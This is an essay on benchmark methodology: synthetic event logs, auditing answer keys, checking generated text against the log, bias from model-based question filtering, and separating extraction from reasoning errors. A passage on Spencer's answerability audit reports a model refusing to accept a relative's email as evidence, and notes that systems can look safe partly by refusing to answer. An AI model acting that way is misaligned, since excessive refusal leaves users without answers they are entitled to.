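These figures are about voting. Auditing is easier, because a single disagreement is enough to make someone investigate. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If one of the 21 faulty programs had produced an answer key, a program picked at random from the other 47 to audit it would have had a 57% chance of being one of those 27 and exposing every error that the tests could reveal. A cheap audit by another model is therefore worth running, even though its agreement is weaker evidence than a person's would be.

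The remaining shared errors tend to be in the difficult or unclear parts of a rule, which people can check by hand. For order 17, someone who knows the company's policy could label a few dozen histories before seeing either program's output. These histories should include withdrawals on the day of payment, repeated approvals and orders that the company pays for twice.

EnvOS has an example of an error that such a list could catch. Kadu and colleagues deliberately corrupted archived records to test their checks, and in one case they gave one insurance claim two approvals. Under their rules, this attempt should have counted as a failure by the agent. Three implementations instead rejected it as a faulty experiment, because all three relied on a claim having only one approval. Since they agreed, comparing them did not reveal the error. A much simpler 108-line script that just counted the approvals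 classified the attempt correctly.

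## Turning the log into text and checking that the text supports the answers

A label can match the hidden event log and still be unfair to the tested system, because the text generated from the log may leave out a fact, contradict it, or add an event that never happened.

The label for order 17 is "violation", but a careful reader of any of the texts below would answer "no violation", and the scorer would mark that answer wrong.

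| Fault | What the emails contain | Why the reader goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about Ben's withdrawal | Ben's approval seems to be in effect |
| Contradiction | Ben writes on day 3 that he is happy for 17 to go ahead | Ben's approval seems to be in effect |
| Addition | All four events, plus a line in which Ben's manager mentions approving 17 | The manager's approval seems to be in effect |

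An audit implementation can't find these faults because it reads the same log as the original program, so someone has to compare the log with the text.

### Templates

RIKER's documents come from templates, prepared passages with gaps for names, dates and amounts. After filling the database, Roig's program chooses a formal, semi-formal or casual style, an order for the sections and some standard wording, then copies the database values into the gaps. It leaves out any clause that the database lists as absent.

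No language model is involved, so a missing or invented fact can only come from a bug in the program or a badly written template. These errors are fairly easy to find, because a second program can use the templates to extract the values from each document and compare them with the database. Roig had another reason to avoid language models, citing evidence that smaller ones are biased towards benchmark data they generated.

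The drawback is that templates make extraction easier. If a generator uses only three phrasings for a withdrawal, a system can find every withdrawal by searching for them. Roig also acknowledges that RIKER's documents lack the scanning errors, inconsistent formatting and contradictions found in real documents.

### A model with a list of required facts

Spencer uses a language model to get more natural text, and controls it with a list of facts for each chat or email.

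1. The generator takes an event from the life script and lists the facts that the text must convey.
2. Amazon's model Nova Pro writes the chat or email from this list.
3. A verifier checks that every fact on the list appears in the text.
4. If a fact is missing, Nova Pro writes the text again.
5. If a fact is still missing after the permitted retries, the generator keeps the text and attaches a warning.

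The models that answer the questions and grade the answers come from a different company than Nova Pro, so they are not specially adapted to its style.

Retries are only as good as the verifier. Suppose that each draft omits a particular fact 10% of the time, and that the verifier notices 90% of omissions and never rejects a good draft. With up to three drafts, the chances of ending with a faulty text are

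omission without a warning = 0.01 × (1 + 0.09 + 0.09²) ≈ 1.1%

omission with a warning = 0.09³ ≈ 0.07%

The retries reduce omissions from 10% to about 1.2%, but 15 out of 16 remaining omissions carry no warning. Further retries would hardly help, because the verifier has already accepted the texts with these unflagged omissions.

Retries can also make the benchmark easier. If the verifier doesn't recognise Ben's request to have his name taken off 17 as a withdrawal, it will reject the email until the generator produces a version that says something like "I withdraw my approval". The label is still fair, but the generator has discarded an email that would have tested how well a system reads, and the replacement favours systems that interpret text the way the verifier does.

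OrgForge also puts the facts in the prompt. A prompt for a morning status meeting, for example, lists the tickets each engineer owns and tells the model to mention no others. If a model writes a friendly, approving code review but puts "changes requested" in the separate verdict field, the engine uses the field. This protects the log, as Flynt says, but the text then contradicts the log, because anyone who reads the review will conclude that the reviewer approved the code.

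Better instructions might reduce such mistakes, but the text would still need checking. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, reports that a generator model repeatedly failed to produce output with a requested property, and recommends filtering the output rather than relying on the request.

### Missing facts and invented facts

Fidelity has two sides:

planted facts present = facts from the log that the text states ÷ facts from the log that it should state

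stated facts supported = facts in the text that the log supports ÷ all facts in the text

These two measures are often called recall and precision. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) applies them to medical notes, with the original human-written note in place of a log. It splits each note into single claims and checks whether the other note entails them.

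| Text for order 17 | Planted facts present | Stated facts supported | Answer from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four events | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Violation |
| The withdrawal is missing | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | No violation |
| The four events and an invented approval | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | No violation |

A verifier that only checks the text for each planted fact would give a perfect score to the text with the invented approval. Spencer's verifier works this way, and Spencer leaves a two-sided check for future work. Each retry can also introduce new invented details that the verifier doesn't check for.

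Invented facts are harder to find because nobody has a list of them. Most of what makes an email realistic, such as a remark about the weather, isn't in the log, and rejecting every such detail would leave very dull emails. Only additions that could change a label matter. For order 17, a checker can look for every request, approval, withdrawal and payment in the text and compare each one with the log. This involves extraction, but it isn't circular, because the labels still come from the log. An extraction mistake causes a false alarm or misses an invented fact, but it never changes the answer key.

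This check matters most for questions about things that didn't happen. If a model adds "as I told your support team on Monday" to an email from a customer who never contacted support in the log, the question "Which customers never contacted support?" has a different answer in the text than in the log.

Whether a planted fact counts as present depends on how strictly the checker defines presence. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) searches each note for each value, or a known synonym, as a string of characters. Across 3,137 notes with 17,722 values to find, the median note contained 57% of its values, and only 162 notes contained all of them. Some of those values were only meant to influence the note, so a missing value isn't always an error. String matching also produces false positives, such as finding "withdrawn" in "Ben has not withdrawn his approval", and false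 negatives, such as finding no match for it in Ben's request to have his name taken off.

*AFCS* (2026), which generates training text from Wikipedia articles, has a language model judge each fact by a much stricter standard. The text must explicitly state the exact value and connect it to the right subject. A year doesn't count if the fact is a full date, and neither does anything the reader has to infer. That standard makes sense for text meant to teach facts to a model, but a benchmark that tests inference needs a looser one. Ben's indirect email, for example, would fail AFCS's rule even though a person could understand it.

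Human readers can make this judgement for a sample. For *SynthWorlds* (2025), a benchmark set in parallel invented worlds, two researchers checked 798 facts on 28 generated pages and marked each one as expressed, not expressed or inconsistent with the page. They found no inconsistencies, and 98.8% of the facts were present. They agreed on 99.5% of the facts on the seven pages they both checked. This is strong evidence that the pages state the intended facts, but checking a list of facts wouldn't reveal added claims unrelated to anything on the list.

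Even if the text contains nearly every fact, it can lack complete evidence for many questions. If each fact is present with probability r, independently of the others, the probability that the text contains all k facts a question needs is rᵏ. At r = 0.988, that is 95% for the four events of order 17 but only 33% for a count of 92 meals. One missing meal often won't change the answer if the options are broad ranges, but it would if the question asked for the exact number.

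### OrgForge's fidelity experiment

Flynt compared OrgForge's text with text from two simpler methods, using ten incidents for each. In the "chained" method, a model wrote five documents from a short brief and saw all the earlier ones each time. In the "parallel" method, it wrote each of the five documents from the brief alone.

The fidelity score combines three measures:

fidelity = 0.35 × names + 0.45 × entailment + 0.20 × numbers

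"Names" is the share of the people and identifiers in the reference that the text mentions. For "entailment", a small language model judges whether the text implies each reference fact. "Numbers" measures whether figures match to within 15%. OrgForge's tickets scored 0.95, 1 and 1 on the three measures, for a combined score of about 0.98.

| | OrgForge | Chained | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents per incident | 19.5 on average | 5 | 5 |
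| Fidelity | 0.996 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Reference for fidelity | The log's record of the incident opening | The brief | The brief |
| Agreement on names | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Basis of agreement | Share of the names mentioned that are in the log's records | Overlap between pairs of documents | Overlap between pairs of documents |

The comparison between the chained and parallel methods is fair, since they had the same brief, number of documents and measures. Seeing the earlier documents raised agreement by 0.20 but fidelity by only 0.008, which is well within the margin of error. According to Flynt, when an early document invents the cause of an outage, the later ones repeat it, so the documents are consistent but false. A benchmark author who checked only whether the documents agreed would miss this. The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't prove it, because a text also loses fidelity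 by leaving facts out, and Flynt breaks the score into its three parts only for OrgForge.

The 0.46 gap between OrgForge and the other methods is harder to interpret because their scores are measured against different references. Suppose the brief contains ten facts and the log's record contains four of them. A text that states only those four would score 100% against the record and 40% against the brief.

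Flynt argues that having more documents puts OrgForge at a disadvantage, since it has about 1,900 pairs of documents that could disagree, compared with 100 for each of the other two methods. But OrgForge's agreement score comes from checking names against the log, not from comparing pairs. Suppose one document mentions Ana and Redis, and another mentions Ben and Redis. If all three names are in the log, the documents score 100% by OrgForge's measure, but only 33% by the measure for the other two methods, because they share one of the three names.

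A fairer test would have every method produce the same five types of document from the same record, vary only how the model is given the facts, and score all the documents against that record. The current experiment is good evidence that OrgForge's documents state the facts in their prompts, but only weak evidence of how much better they are than the alternatives.

Some labels can be unfair even when the fidelity score is 0.996. All three parts of the score start from the reference facts, so details added to the text lower it little or not at all. The agreement score would catch an invented employee, but not an invented approval by a real one. The 15% tolerance is also too loose for some questions. For example, the $200 credit is based on a 62.3-hour outage. A document that gave 70 hours would pass, but an outage of that length would have ended on day 11 instead of day 10, and the credit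 would have been $300. The breakdown by document type covers tickets, code changes and wiki pages, but not chat threads, which make up 3,158 of the 4,788 documents in OrgForge's 60-day run.

### Course reviews that don't express their labels

Models can be much less faithful than this when the prompt also asks for realism. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) generated 10,000 student reviews of courses. For each review, a program drew one to three labels, such as a negative opinion of the workload. GPT-5-nano then wrote the review, under instructions to mention some topics only in passing and not to go through them like a checklist.

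The stronger model GPT-5.2 audited 250 of the reviews under strict instructions, and three people independently labelled a separate sample of 300.

| Check on each label | GPT-5.2 | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|
| The review mentions the topic | 77% | 70% |
| The review expresses the intended opinion | 42% | 38% |

Only 21% of the reviews in GPT-5.2's sample expressed every label correctly. The two checks used different samples but gave similar results, so the low rates aren't just due to a harsh auditor.

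The choice of generator doesn't fully explain this. When Aperstein and Apartsin gave 150 prompts to four models, GPT-5.2 found the intended opinion in 76% to 90% of the outputs, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, 76%, which was still far above its 42% in the main audit. A fidelity rate therefore applies only to the prompts used to measure it, and an author who changes the prompts has to measure it again.

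These faults lower the scores of tested systems. A trained topic detector scored 0.276 out of 1 on the full test set and 0.307 on the reviews where a model-based audit had found support for every label. Some of that gain may come from the audit keeping reviews that are easier to understand, but some of the detector's apparent errors were clearly errors in the benchmark.

The people judged only the topics each review was labelled with. If a review labelled for workload also complains about an unfair exam, a system that correctly reports the exam complaint loses points. Aperstein and Apartsin say they didn't measure how often this happens.

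### Evidence outside the supplied text

A complete set of documents may support an answer even when the part the system receives doesn't. Alam found this fault in the venture-financing benchmark. The human labeller read each whole document, but the tested models saw only an excerpt, which Alam calls a window.

Alam used a program to search for the quotations that support the labels. It found 416, confirmed that 5 were missing, and could not check 49. These totals seem to describe the full documents, because 34 quotations were missing from the windows. Three of those 34 were also missing from the full documents, and two others were missing only from the full documents, so 36 questions failed the audit.

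The text can contain the evidence for an answer even when the quotation is missing. The evidence was absent for 17 of the 36 questions. For another 17, the answer was an ownership percentage that the person had calculated, and the window contained both numbers needed. The last two had labels that Alam couldn't trace to any document, although their windows contained enough to answer the questions.

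Alam also asked each of twelve model configurations every question 20 times and counted how often a configuration's answers to the same question differed. They differed in 34% of model-question pairs for questions whose evidence was absent, 19% for the calculated percentages, and 9% for questions that passed the audit.

Missing evidence seemed a likely cause of the inconsistent answers, so Alam moved the window for ten questions to include the quotation, keeping its length the same. Inconsistency fell from 27% to 21%, short of the 16% target Alam had set in advance, and the drop could easily be chance. Ten questions are too few to show that moving the window never helps. But the result means inconsistent answers aren't a reliable sign of missing evidence, so authors have to check for the evidence itself.

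This check is easier with a hidden log because the generator can store which document states each event. A program can then check that the system receives all the documents needed to answer a question. For calculated answers, the program should look for the inputs instead of the result. The order 17 emails have to state all four events, but they don't need to contain the word "violation".

### Questions that a model can't answer

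An answerability audit directly tests whether the finished text supports the answers. Spencer gave a language model all the text about each invented person, asked it every question, and dropped the questions it got wrong. The model answered 215 of 220 questions correctly (97.7%).

The advantage of this method is that it can catch any kind of fault that changes an answer, including inventions, and it did expose one. But it catches an invention only if a question depends on it, and a lucky guess can hide a missing fact. Guessing probably had little effect here, since a model with no access to the histories scored only 15% on Spencer's short-history questions. With yes/no questions like the one about order 17, though, about half of the questions that lacked evidence would pass the check by guessing.

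For the five questions that failed, the answer appeared only in an email from someone else, such as a relative, and the model declined to treat the email as proof. This caution helps a system elsewhere in Spencer's benchmark, which plants false claims in received mail. But most people would believe an aunt who writes that a family dinner has moved to another restaurant. Dropping such questions removes a penalty for excessive distrust, and Spencer acknowledges that a system can look safe partly by refusing to answer.

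### How dropping questions favours the model that chose them

The five questions illustrate a wider problem with filtering by a model's answers. Every remaining label comes from the log, but the model has influenced which questions stay in the benchmark.

Suppose all the questions are fair and the author drops those that a filtering model gets wrong. Let m be the share that the filtering model gets wrong, b the share that a tested system gets wrong, and c the share that both get wrong. The tested system's score on the remaining questions is

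score = (1 − m − b + c) / (1 − m)

In the table, the filtering model is wrong on 10% of the questions.

| Tested system | b | c | True accuracy | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filtering model, giving the same answers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% | 100% |
| A model that shares many of its errors | 0.10 | 0.06 | 90% | 95.6% |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% | 90% |
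| More accurate, independent errors | 0.05 | 0.005 | 95% | 95% |

The model that shares many errors with the filter now beats a system that makes half as many mistakes. This is the same kind of bias that a circular key produces, even though none of the labels here is wrong. The model's value of c corresponds to the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among frontier models.

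The effect can't be large if the filter removes few questions. Dropping 5 of 220 changes a system's score by at most 2.3 points. But two of Spencer's memory systems were only one point apart on the short histories, so removing even a few questions could affect a close ranking.

Authors also remove questions that models find too easy. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested four models on 2,200 candidate questions and kept the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. This selection would put those four models at a disadvantage on the benchmark. All four failed 147 of these questions, which could mean that the questions were hard, ambiguous or invalid. People reviewed all 1,013 by hand rather than judging them from the models' answers.

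Authors can test for bias from either kind of filter. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* used seven models to select questions by difficulty and ran a leave-one-out experiment to see whether this favoured them. The ranking stayed the same, and the scores of mid-ranked models shifted by no more than 3%. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer. It subtracts each model's average and each question's average from the scores, which can reveal whether a family does unusually well on questions it helped to select.

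### Checks that don't let a model decide

It is safest to drop a question for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's answer to it. A program can reject a question if a required document is missing or lacks a name or amount from the log, or if the writing model reached its length limit. The length check is trivial to add and would have caught the 841 of 10,000 course reviews that stopped at the limit. People have to judge cases these rules don't cover, such as whether Ben's indirect email expresses a withdrawal.

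A model's failure can still be a useful reason for a person to check the question. The person should read the documents without seeing the label or the model's answer, then decide whether the text supports one answer. If it does, the question stays, even if many models fail it. If a fact is missing, the author can usually fix the email and keep the question. The person should also read a random sample of the questions that the model answered correctly, since those may contain invented details or depend on guesses.

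Human review doesn't completely remove the selection effect if models' answers determine which questions people review. The seven ambiguous questions that Alam dropped were found because nearly all the models disagreed with the labels. In one, the excerpt gave prices from two share issues and the question didn't specify which. Dropping the seven questions was reasonable, but it also raised the models' measured accuracy, because they had been marked wrong on all of them. An equally ambiguous question would have stayed if the models had happened to agree with its label. Publishing scores with and without the dropped questions would show how much difference the review made.

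Rule-based checks need testing too. An early version of Alam's program looked up documents under the wrong identifiers and never opened the sources for 150 of the 470 questions. It also rejected eight valid quotations because they contained ellipses or inserted words. Alam found both bugs by examining the rejections, and now recommends running a checker on examples known to be good before trusting its count of failures. It should also be run on examples known to be bad. For order 17, an author could delete Ben's withdrawal from one copy of the emails, add an approval by his manager to another, and see whether the checker reports both.

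## Measuring extraction errors and reasoning errors separately

A wrong answer can come from an extraction error or a reasoning error, and the score is the same either way. With a hidden event log, a researcher can replace either step with a perfect version and see how much the score improves.

### Five conditions

The researcher asks the same questions under five conditions, using the same model wherever the tested system needs one. The scores here are invented.

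| Condition | Procedure for order 17 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on the true log | A program applies the rule to the four logged events | 100% |
| Model on the true log | The model reads the four logged events and the company's rule, then answers | 92% |
| Rule on events from template text | The model extracts events from template emails, and the program applies the rule to them | 90% |
| Rule on events from model-written text | The same, but another language model wrote the emails | 84% |
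| Model on the text alone | The model reads the model-written emails and answers directly | 75% |

Applying the rule to the true log has to score 100%, because the author computed the labels that way. A lower score means the test software has a fault, such as a scorer that rejects "Violation" because of its capital letter.

| Comparison | Loss | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| On the true log, the model instead of the rule | 8 points | Reasoning errors when all the events are correct |
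| With the rule, template text instead of the true log | 10 points | Extraction errors on plain, predictable text |
| With the rule, model-written text instead of template text | 6 points | Extra extraction errors on natural writing, plus facts that the writing model omitted or changed |
| On model-written text, the model alone instead of extraction and the rule | 9 points | The cost of leaving the reasoning to the model |

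A fidelity check can separate the two causes of the 6-point loss. If people find that the emails no longer support the label for 2% of the questions, the writing model's errors account for up to 2 of the 6 points.

The last difference can also favor reading the original text. Extraction forces a text into a fixed set of event types, but a model that reads the original can use details that don't fit any of them. On Spencer's short histories, a model that read each person's entire history scored 97.9%, while the best memory system, which answered from stored extracts, scored 96.8%.

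### Why the losses need not add up

In the invented scores, the model loses 8 points to reasoning errors when it works from the true log, and 16 points to extraction errors on model-written text. These losses add up to 24 points, but the model loses 25 when it works from the text alone.

The total loss depends on how much the two sets of failed questions overlap. If the 8% that fail through reasoning were all among the 16% that fail through extraction, the combined loss could be only 16 points. If the two kinds of failure were independent and either one made the answer wrong, the score would be 0.92 × 0.84 = 77%, a loss of 23 points. With yes/no questions, two mistakes can cancel. A system might miss Ben's withdrawal, wrongly decide that Ben had no authority to approve the order, and correctly answer "violation".

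With a 25-point loss, at least 1% of the questions fail only when the model has to read and reason at once, because at most 24% fail in one of the separate tests. The model may track events less carefully when nobody asks it to list them. A sixth condition could test this by giving the model its own list of extracted events without the emails. The extra point could also be chance, since it is only two answers out of 200.

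The size of each loss also depends on which step the researcher fixes first. Giving the model the correct events raises its score by 17 points, from 75% to 92%. If a program already does the reasoning, correct events add 16 points.

In real systems the steps can interact much more strongly. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, stored LoCoMo's conversations in three ways and searched each store in three ways:

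| Stored as | Search by meaning | Search by keyword | Both, with a model ranking the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pieces of conversation | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

The effect of summarising on accuracy depends on the search method. Compared with raw text, accuracy with summaries is 7.8 points lower when the system searches by meaning but 3.5 points higher when it searches by keyword. Yuan and colleagues also group facts that never reached the store with facts that the search failed to find. With a hidden log, a researcher could check the store for each fact and count the two kinds of error separately.

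### Models that read the correct records

On long records, reasoning can cause nearly all the errors. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave models documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times, with one swap per line, and asked where everyone ended up. Extraction is easy here because every line follows the same template. A simple text-matching pattern and a short program solved all 15 documents.

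Working alone, only three of ten models solved all five 1,000-swap documents, and four solved none. Lee then had seven of these models list the swaps and used a program to apply them. All seven solved all five documents. They included the four that had solved none, so those four could read the lines but lost track of the rooms when working alone.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the strongest models, solved every 1,000-swap document with or without the program. Using it for the reasoning still cut Sonnet's median time from 136 seconds to 10.

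Values are harder to extract from ordinary prose. Lee also trained a small model to find the value that people had recorded in 500 free-form comments from software projects. It was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that relied on how often each value occurred. This model was much smaller than the leading ones in the room-swap test, so the results aren't directly comparable.

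In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) compared the difficulty of reading with that of counting, using somewhat older models. Their questions require a model to classify many short texts and then count or compare the classes. Putting the correct class next to each text raised four models' scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in the counting. But they had already removed any text that two other models both misclassified, which made the classification easier than usual.

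Some of the failures in *Oolong* were missing answers. On 64% of the questions with 256,000-token inputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before answering. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and often called the task impossible. Researchers should count missing answers separately so they don't mistake them for reasoning errors.

An early version of the true-log condition appears in *TimelineQA* (2023), which generates diaries of invented lives and computes many of its answers with database queries. A small model trained for the task scored 59.0% when it received the relevant records and about 33% when it had to find them. Even with the relevant records, its accuracy fell from 85.1% on questions that needed at most ten records to 4.3% on those that needed more than 1,000, partly because the longest sets of records didn't fit in its input. Current models accept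 far more text, but researchers still have to check that the whole log fits.

The model also has to read the true log, so the log's format can affect the score. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) described the same household scenes in eight languages and in a structured format. On questions about how events change a scene, switching from English to structured text raised GPT-4o's score from 52.4% to 61.5% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 61.2% to 49.3%. A low score on the true log may therefore reflect an awkward format, so the log is worth trying both as a table and as plain sentences.

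Models can't already know about order 17 because it belongs to an invented world. *RFCLLM* (2026) lacks this advantage because it asks models about the public documents that define internet protocols. Models did best with a table made by people, though even then they scored below 90% on one of the harder tasks and below 80% on another. With passages that a model had selected from the documents, they did only slightly better than with no documents. They had probably learned much about these protocols in training, which makes it hard to measure how well they read.

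### Answers that need several facts

Suppose that a question needs k facts. Let r be the probability that the text states a given fact, and x the probability that the extractor recovers a fact that the text states. The probability that all k facts survive both steps is

(rx)ᵏ

With r = 0.99, x = 0.85 and k = 3, this is 0.8415³, or about 60%. For one fact it is 84%, and for ten it is 18%. Nearly all the loss comes from extraction. If every text stated all its facts, the 60% would rise only to 61%, while perfect extraction would raise it to 97%.

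The formula assumes that each fact is lost independently and with the same probability. If all three facts are in one email and the extractor extracts either all of them or none, up to 84% of the questions keep all three. If no question loses more than one fact, only 52% do. With the same rates for individual facts, the share can be anywhere between these two figures.

A failure at one stage often causes a failure at the next. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores memory systems separately on extracting facts, updating them and answering questions. On the shorter of its two datasets, the memory system Mem0 extracted 42.9% of the facts it should have but made only 25.5% of the updates correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute the missing updates mainly to poor extraction, because a system can't properly update a fact that it never stored. Most of the systems missed more than half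 of the updates altogether, so a low rate of wrong updates (under 2% for every system) doesn't show that a system updates facts reliably.

Long chains of events require extremely accurate extraction. In Lee's room-swap test, one small model misread 2 of 5,000 swaps, so its extraction accuracy per swap was x = 0.9996. For a document with 1,000 swaps, the formula gives an expected success rate of 0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 67%, and the model solved three of five such documents. In a longer test with 43,687 events in each sequence, one misreading at event 278 made every later state in that sequence wrong.

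For this reason, Lee reports the share of whole sequences that a model reads without error. This measure doesn't assume that errors within a sequence are independent. In one run, the errors were concentrated near the end of the sequences.

### Missed events that don't change the answer

A system can lose facts and still give the correct answer. For order 17, leaving out one event has these effects:

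| Missing event | Answer from the rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Violation | Yes |
| Ben's approval | Violation | Yes |
| Ben's withdrawal | No violation | No |
| The payment | Not paid | No |

Suppose that the text states all four events and the extractor misses each one 15% of the time, independently. It recovers all four only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). To get the label right, though, it only has to find the payment and avoid finding Ben's approval without his withdrawal:

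0.85 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 74%

A system that overlooks both of Ben's emails answers this question correctly, while one that reads only the first gets it wrong.

An extraction error is more likely to change the answer for room swaps, because missing any single swap changes the final arrangement. However, one of Lee's five 1,000-swap documents happened to end with everyone back where they started, so a program that always answers "nobody moved" gets one of the five right without reading any of them. Four of the models did worse than that on their own.

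The results in *HaluMem* also show that recall of facts and accuracy of answers can differ widely:

| Memory system | Facts extracted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6% | 35.3% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 53.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 67.2% |

Memobase's share of questions answered correctly was more than twice its share of facts extracted, while MemOS scored higher on extracting facts than on answering questions. One likely reason for the high question scores is that the systems tended to keep the important facts. When Chen and colleagues weighted facts by importance, Mem0's recall rose to 65.0%. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS.

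Models can also score much lower on final answers than on extracting evidence. In one set of tasks in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), models averaged about 51 out of 100 for finding evidence and compiling lists, where they could earn partial credit, but only 2.3 for final answers, which had to be exactly right.

An author who has the hidden log can find the events that matter to each question by deleting one event at a time, rerunning the rule, and checking whether the answer changes. For order 17, these are the withdrawal and the payment. An extractor's recall on these events should predict its score better than its recall on all events. However, this method misses events that matter only in combination.

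### Badly stored facts and missed questions

Spencer's memory systems extract facts from chats and emails, store them, and answer questions from the store. Spencer used a language model to check the stored facts against the life script. The model did this for 11 invented people, with three runs of each of two methods of writing to the store, making 66 audits in all.

| | Two-stage writer | Single-call writer |
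|---|---|---|
| Facts stored correctly | 84.5% | 74.6% |
| Errors per audit | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Tokens used for writing | About 4.6 times as many | – |

Spencer then matched the stored facts to the questions that depended on them, which gave 1,092 observations. Systems missed 24.2% of the questions when the underlying fact was distorted or absent from the store, and 1.6% when it was stored correctly. Of the missed questions, 79% depended on a distorted or absent fact.

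The systems still correctly answered about three quarters of the questions about badly stored facts. A distorted record may keep the detail needed to answer the question. For example, it may have the right restaurant but the wrong date.

Spencer calls this a strong association and gives several reasons for not calling it causal. Some facts may be hard both to store and to answer questions about. For example, the model that writes to the store might misread Ben's indirect email, and the answering model might misread it too, even if the store contained every word. The two writers also differ in their procedures and in how many tokens they use. The same language model judged both the stored facts and the answers, so if it misjudged a fact in the same way both times, storage errors and wrong answers would appear linked when they weren't. Nobody had yet compared its audit labels with a person's.

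The two writers also belong to different memory systems, so their effects are hard to isolate. The two-stage writer maintains a summary of limited size, and the single-call writer builds a graph of facts. On the short histories, the summary system scored only one point higher than the graph system, despite the 10-point difference in facts stored correctly. On nine-week histories from a separate set of people, the graph system led by 90.4% to 78.4%, because the summary system had discarded old facts to stay within its limit.

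Spencer proposes an experiment that would combine each writer with each type of store, with the same token budget for all four combinations. Researchers could then compare the two writers on the same question and the same type of store, so the facts would be equally hard for both. If the better writer led to better answers in both stores, that would be good evidence that writing quality matters.

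The life script also allows a more direct test. A program could fill a store with correct facts, damage some at random, and ask all the questions. The damaged facts would be no harder than the others on average, so any extra misses would be due to the damage.

### Recovering event logs from written reports

In *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs*, Seeth, Tavares and Schuster (2026) extracted events from model-written text and then ran fixed programs on them, much like the fourth of the five conditions. They started with real event logs of Italian traffic fines and Dutch hospital patients with sepsis. They used three large models to turn individual cases into police reports or hospital discharge summaries, then used three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to try to recover the original events.

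In earlier work, Buss and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to write the texts and to extract the events. Seeth and colleagues used different models for the two tasks to avoid favouring the extractor. Two people checked 60 of the police reports and rated 95% of them faithful to the events and their order, so a few of the apparent extraction errors may be errors in the writing of the reports.

With one worked example in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B produced event sequences with an average similarity of 0.76 to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on pairs of reports and logs, the average rose to 0.99.

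Seeth and colleagues also ran two standard process-discovery programs, the Inductive Miner and the Heuristics Miner, on the recovered logs. They scored each resulting process model by how well it matched the original cases without allowing too much extra behaviour.

| Source of the events | Similarity of event sequences | Score with the Inductive Miner | Score with the Heuristics Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
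| Original log | 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.99 | 0.51 | Close to 0.90 |
| Ministral 8B, trained | 1.00 | 0.44 | Close to 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Ministral recovered the sequences almost perfectly, while Qwen's sequences were about a fifth too short on average. The two had nearly the same score with the Inductive Miner, but Ministral scored far higher with the Heuristics Miner. The effect of an extraction error therefore depends on the program that uses the events, and a researcher who changes the label rule has to measure that effect again.

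In another test, extractors trained only on reports by GPT-5.1 were tested on reports by Qwen3. Training still helped. With the Heuristics Miner, Llama and Ministral scored 0.36 and 0.40 higher than the versions given one worked example, nearly double. But the results were further from the original log's than when the extractors were trained on reports by all three writers. Seeth and colleagues take this as a sign that the extractors partly learned the style of the training texts.

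That is plausible, but the extractors in this test also trained on only a third as many cases. A fairer comparison would be to train one extractor on GPT-5.1's reports and another on the same number of reports from all three writers, then test both on Qwen3's reports.

### Errors in the records behind the text

Documents can also mislead because the records behind them are wrong. As with the Enron emails, a missing approval could mean that nobody approved the payment or that nobody recorded the approval, and even a perfect reader can't tell which.

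In *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques*, Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen generate data that keeps these two causes apart. They build three models of a process in turn:

1. The base model contains the expected behaviour.
2. The second model adds deviations in behaviour, such as a worker who skips a step.
3. The third model adds recording errors, such as a step that someone performed but the software didn't record.

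Simulating the third model produces an imperfect event log. The generator tags the steps with the deviation or recording error that caused them, and hides the tags from the methods under test. A skipped step and an unrecorded step both leave a gap in the log, but the researcher can use the tags to tell them apart.

Sommers and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented parcel service. They generated 12 small logs, six with a single kind of deviation and six with a single kind of recording error, and used three methods to compare the logs with the expected process. The simplest method, which checks each parcel, worker or van on its own, missed three of the six deviations, including a parcel that jumped the queue. The most detailed method correctly identified who or what was responsible and who or what was affected in nine of the 12 logs.

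Detecting a problem was easier than explaining it. In one log, the software recorded a home delivery as a depot delivery. The courier then rang the customer's doorbell, which isn't part of a depot delivery. All three methods identified the doorbell record as the error instead of the order record. With real data, nobody could have been sure that the methods were wrong. Each log covers only two parcels and one kind of fault, so the results illustrate what the methods can do but don't measure how often they succeed.

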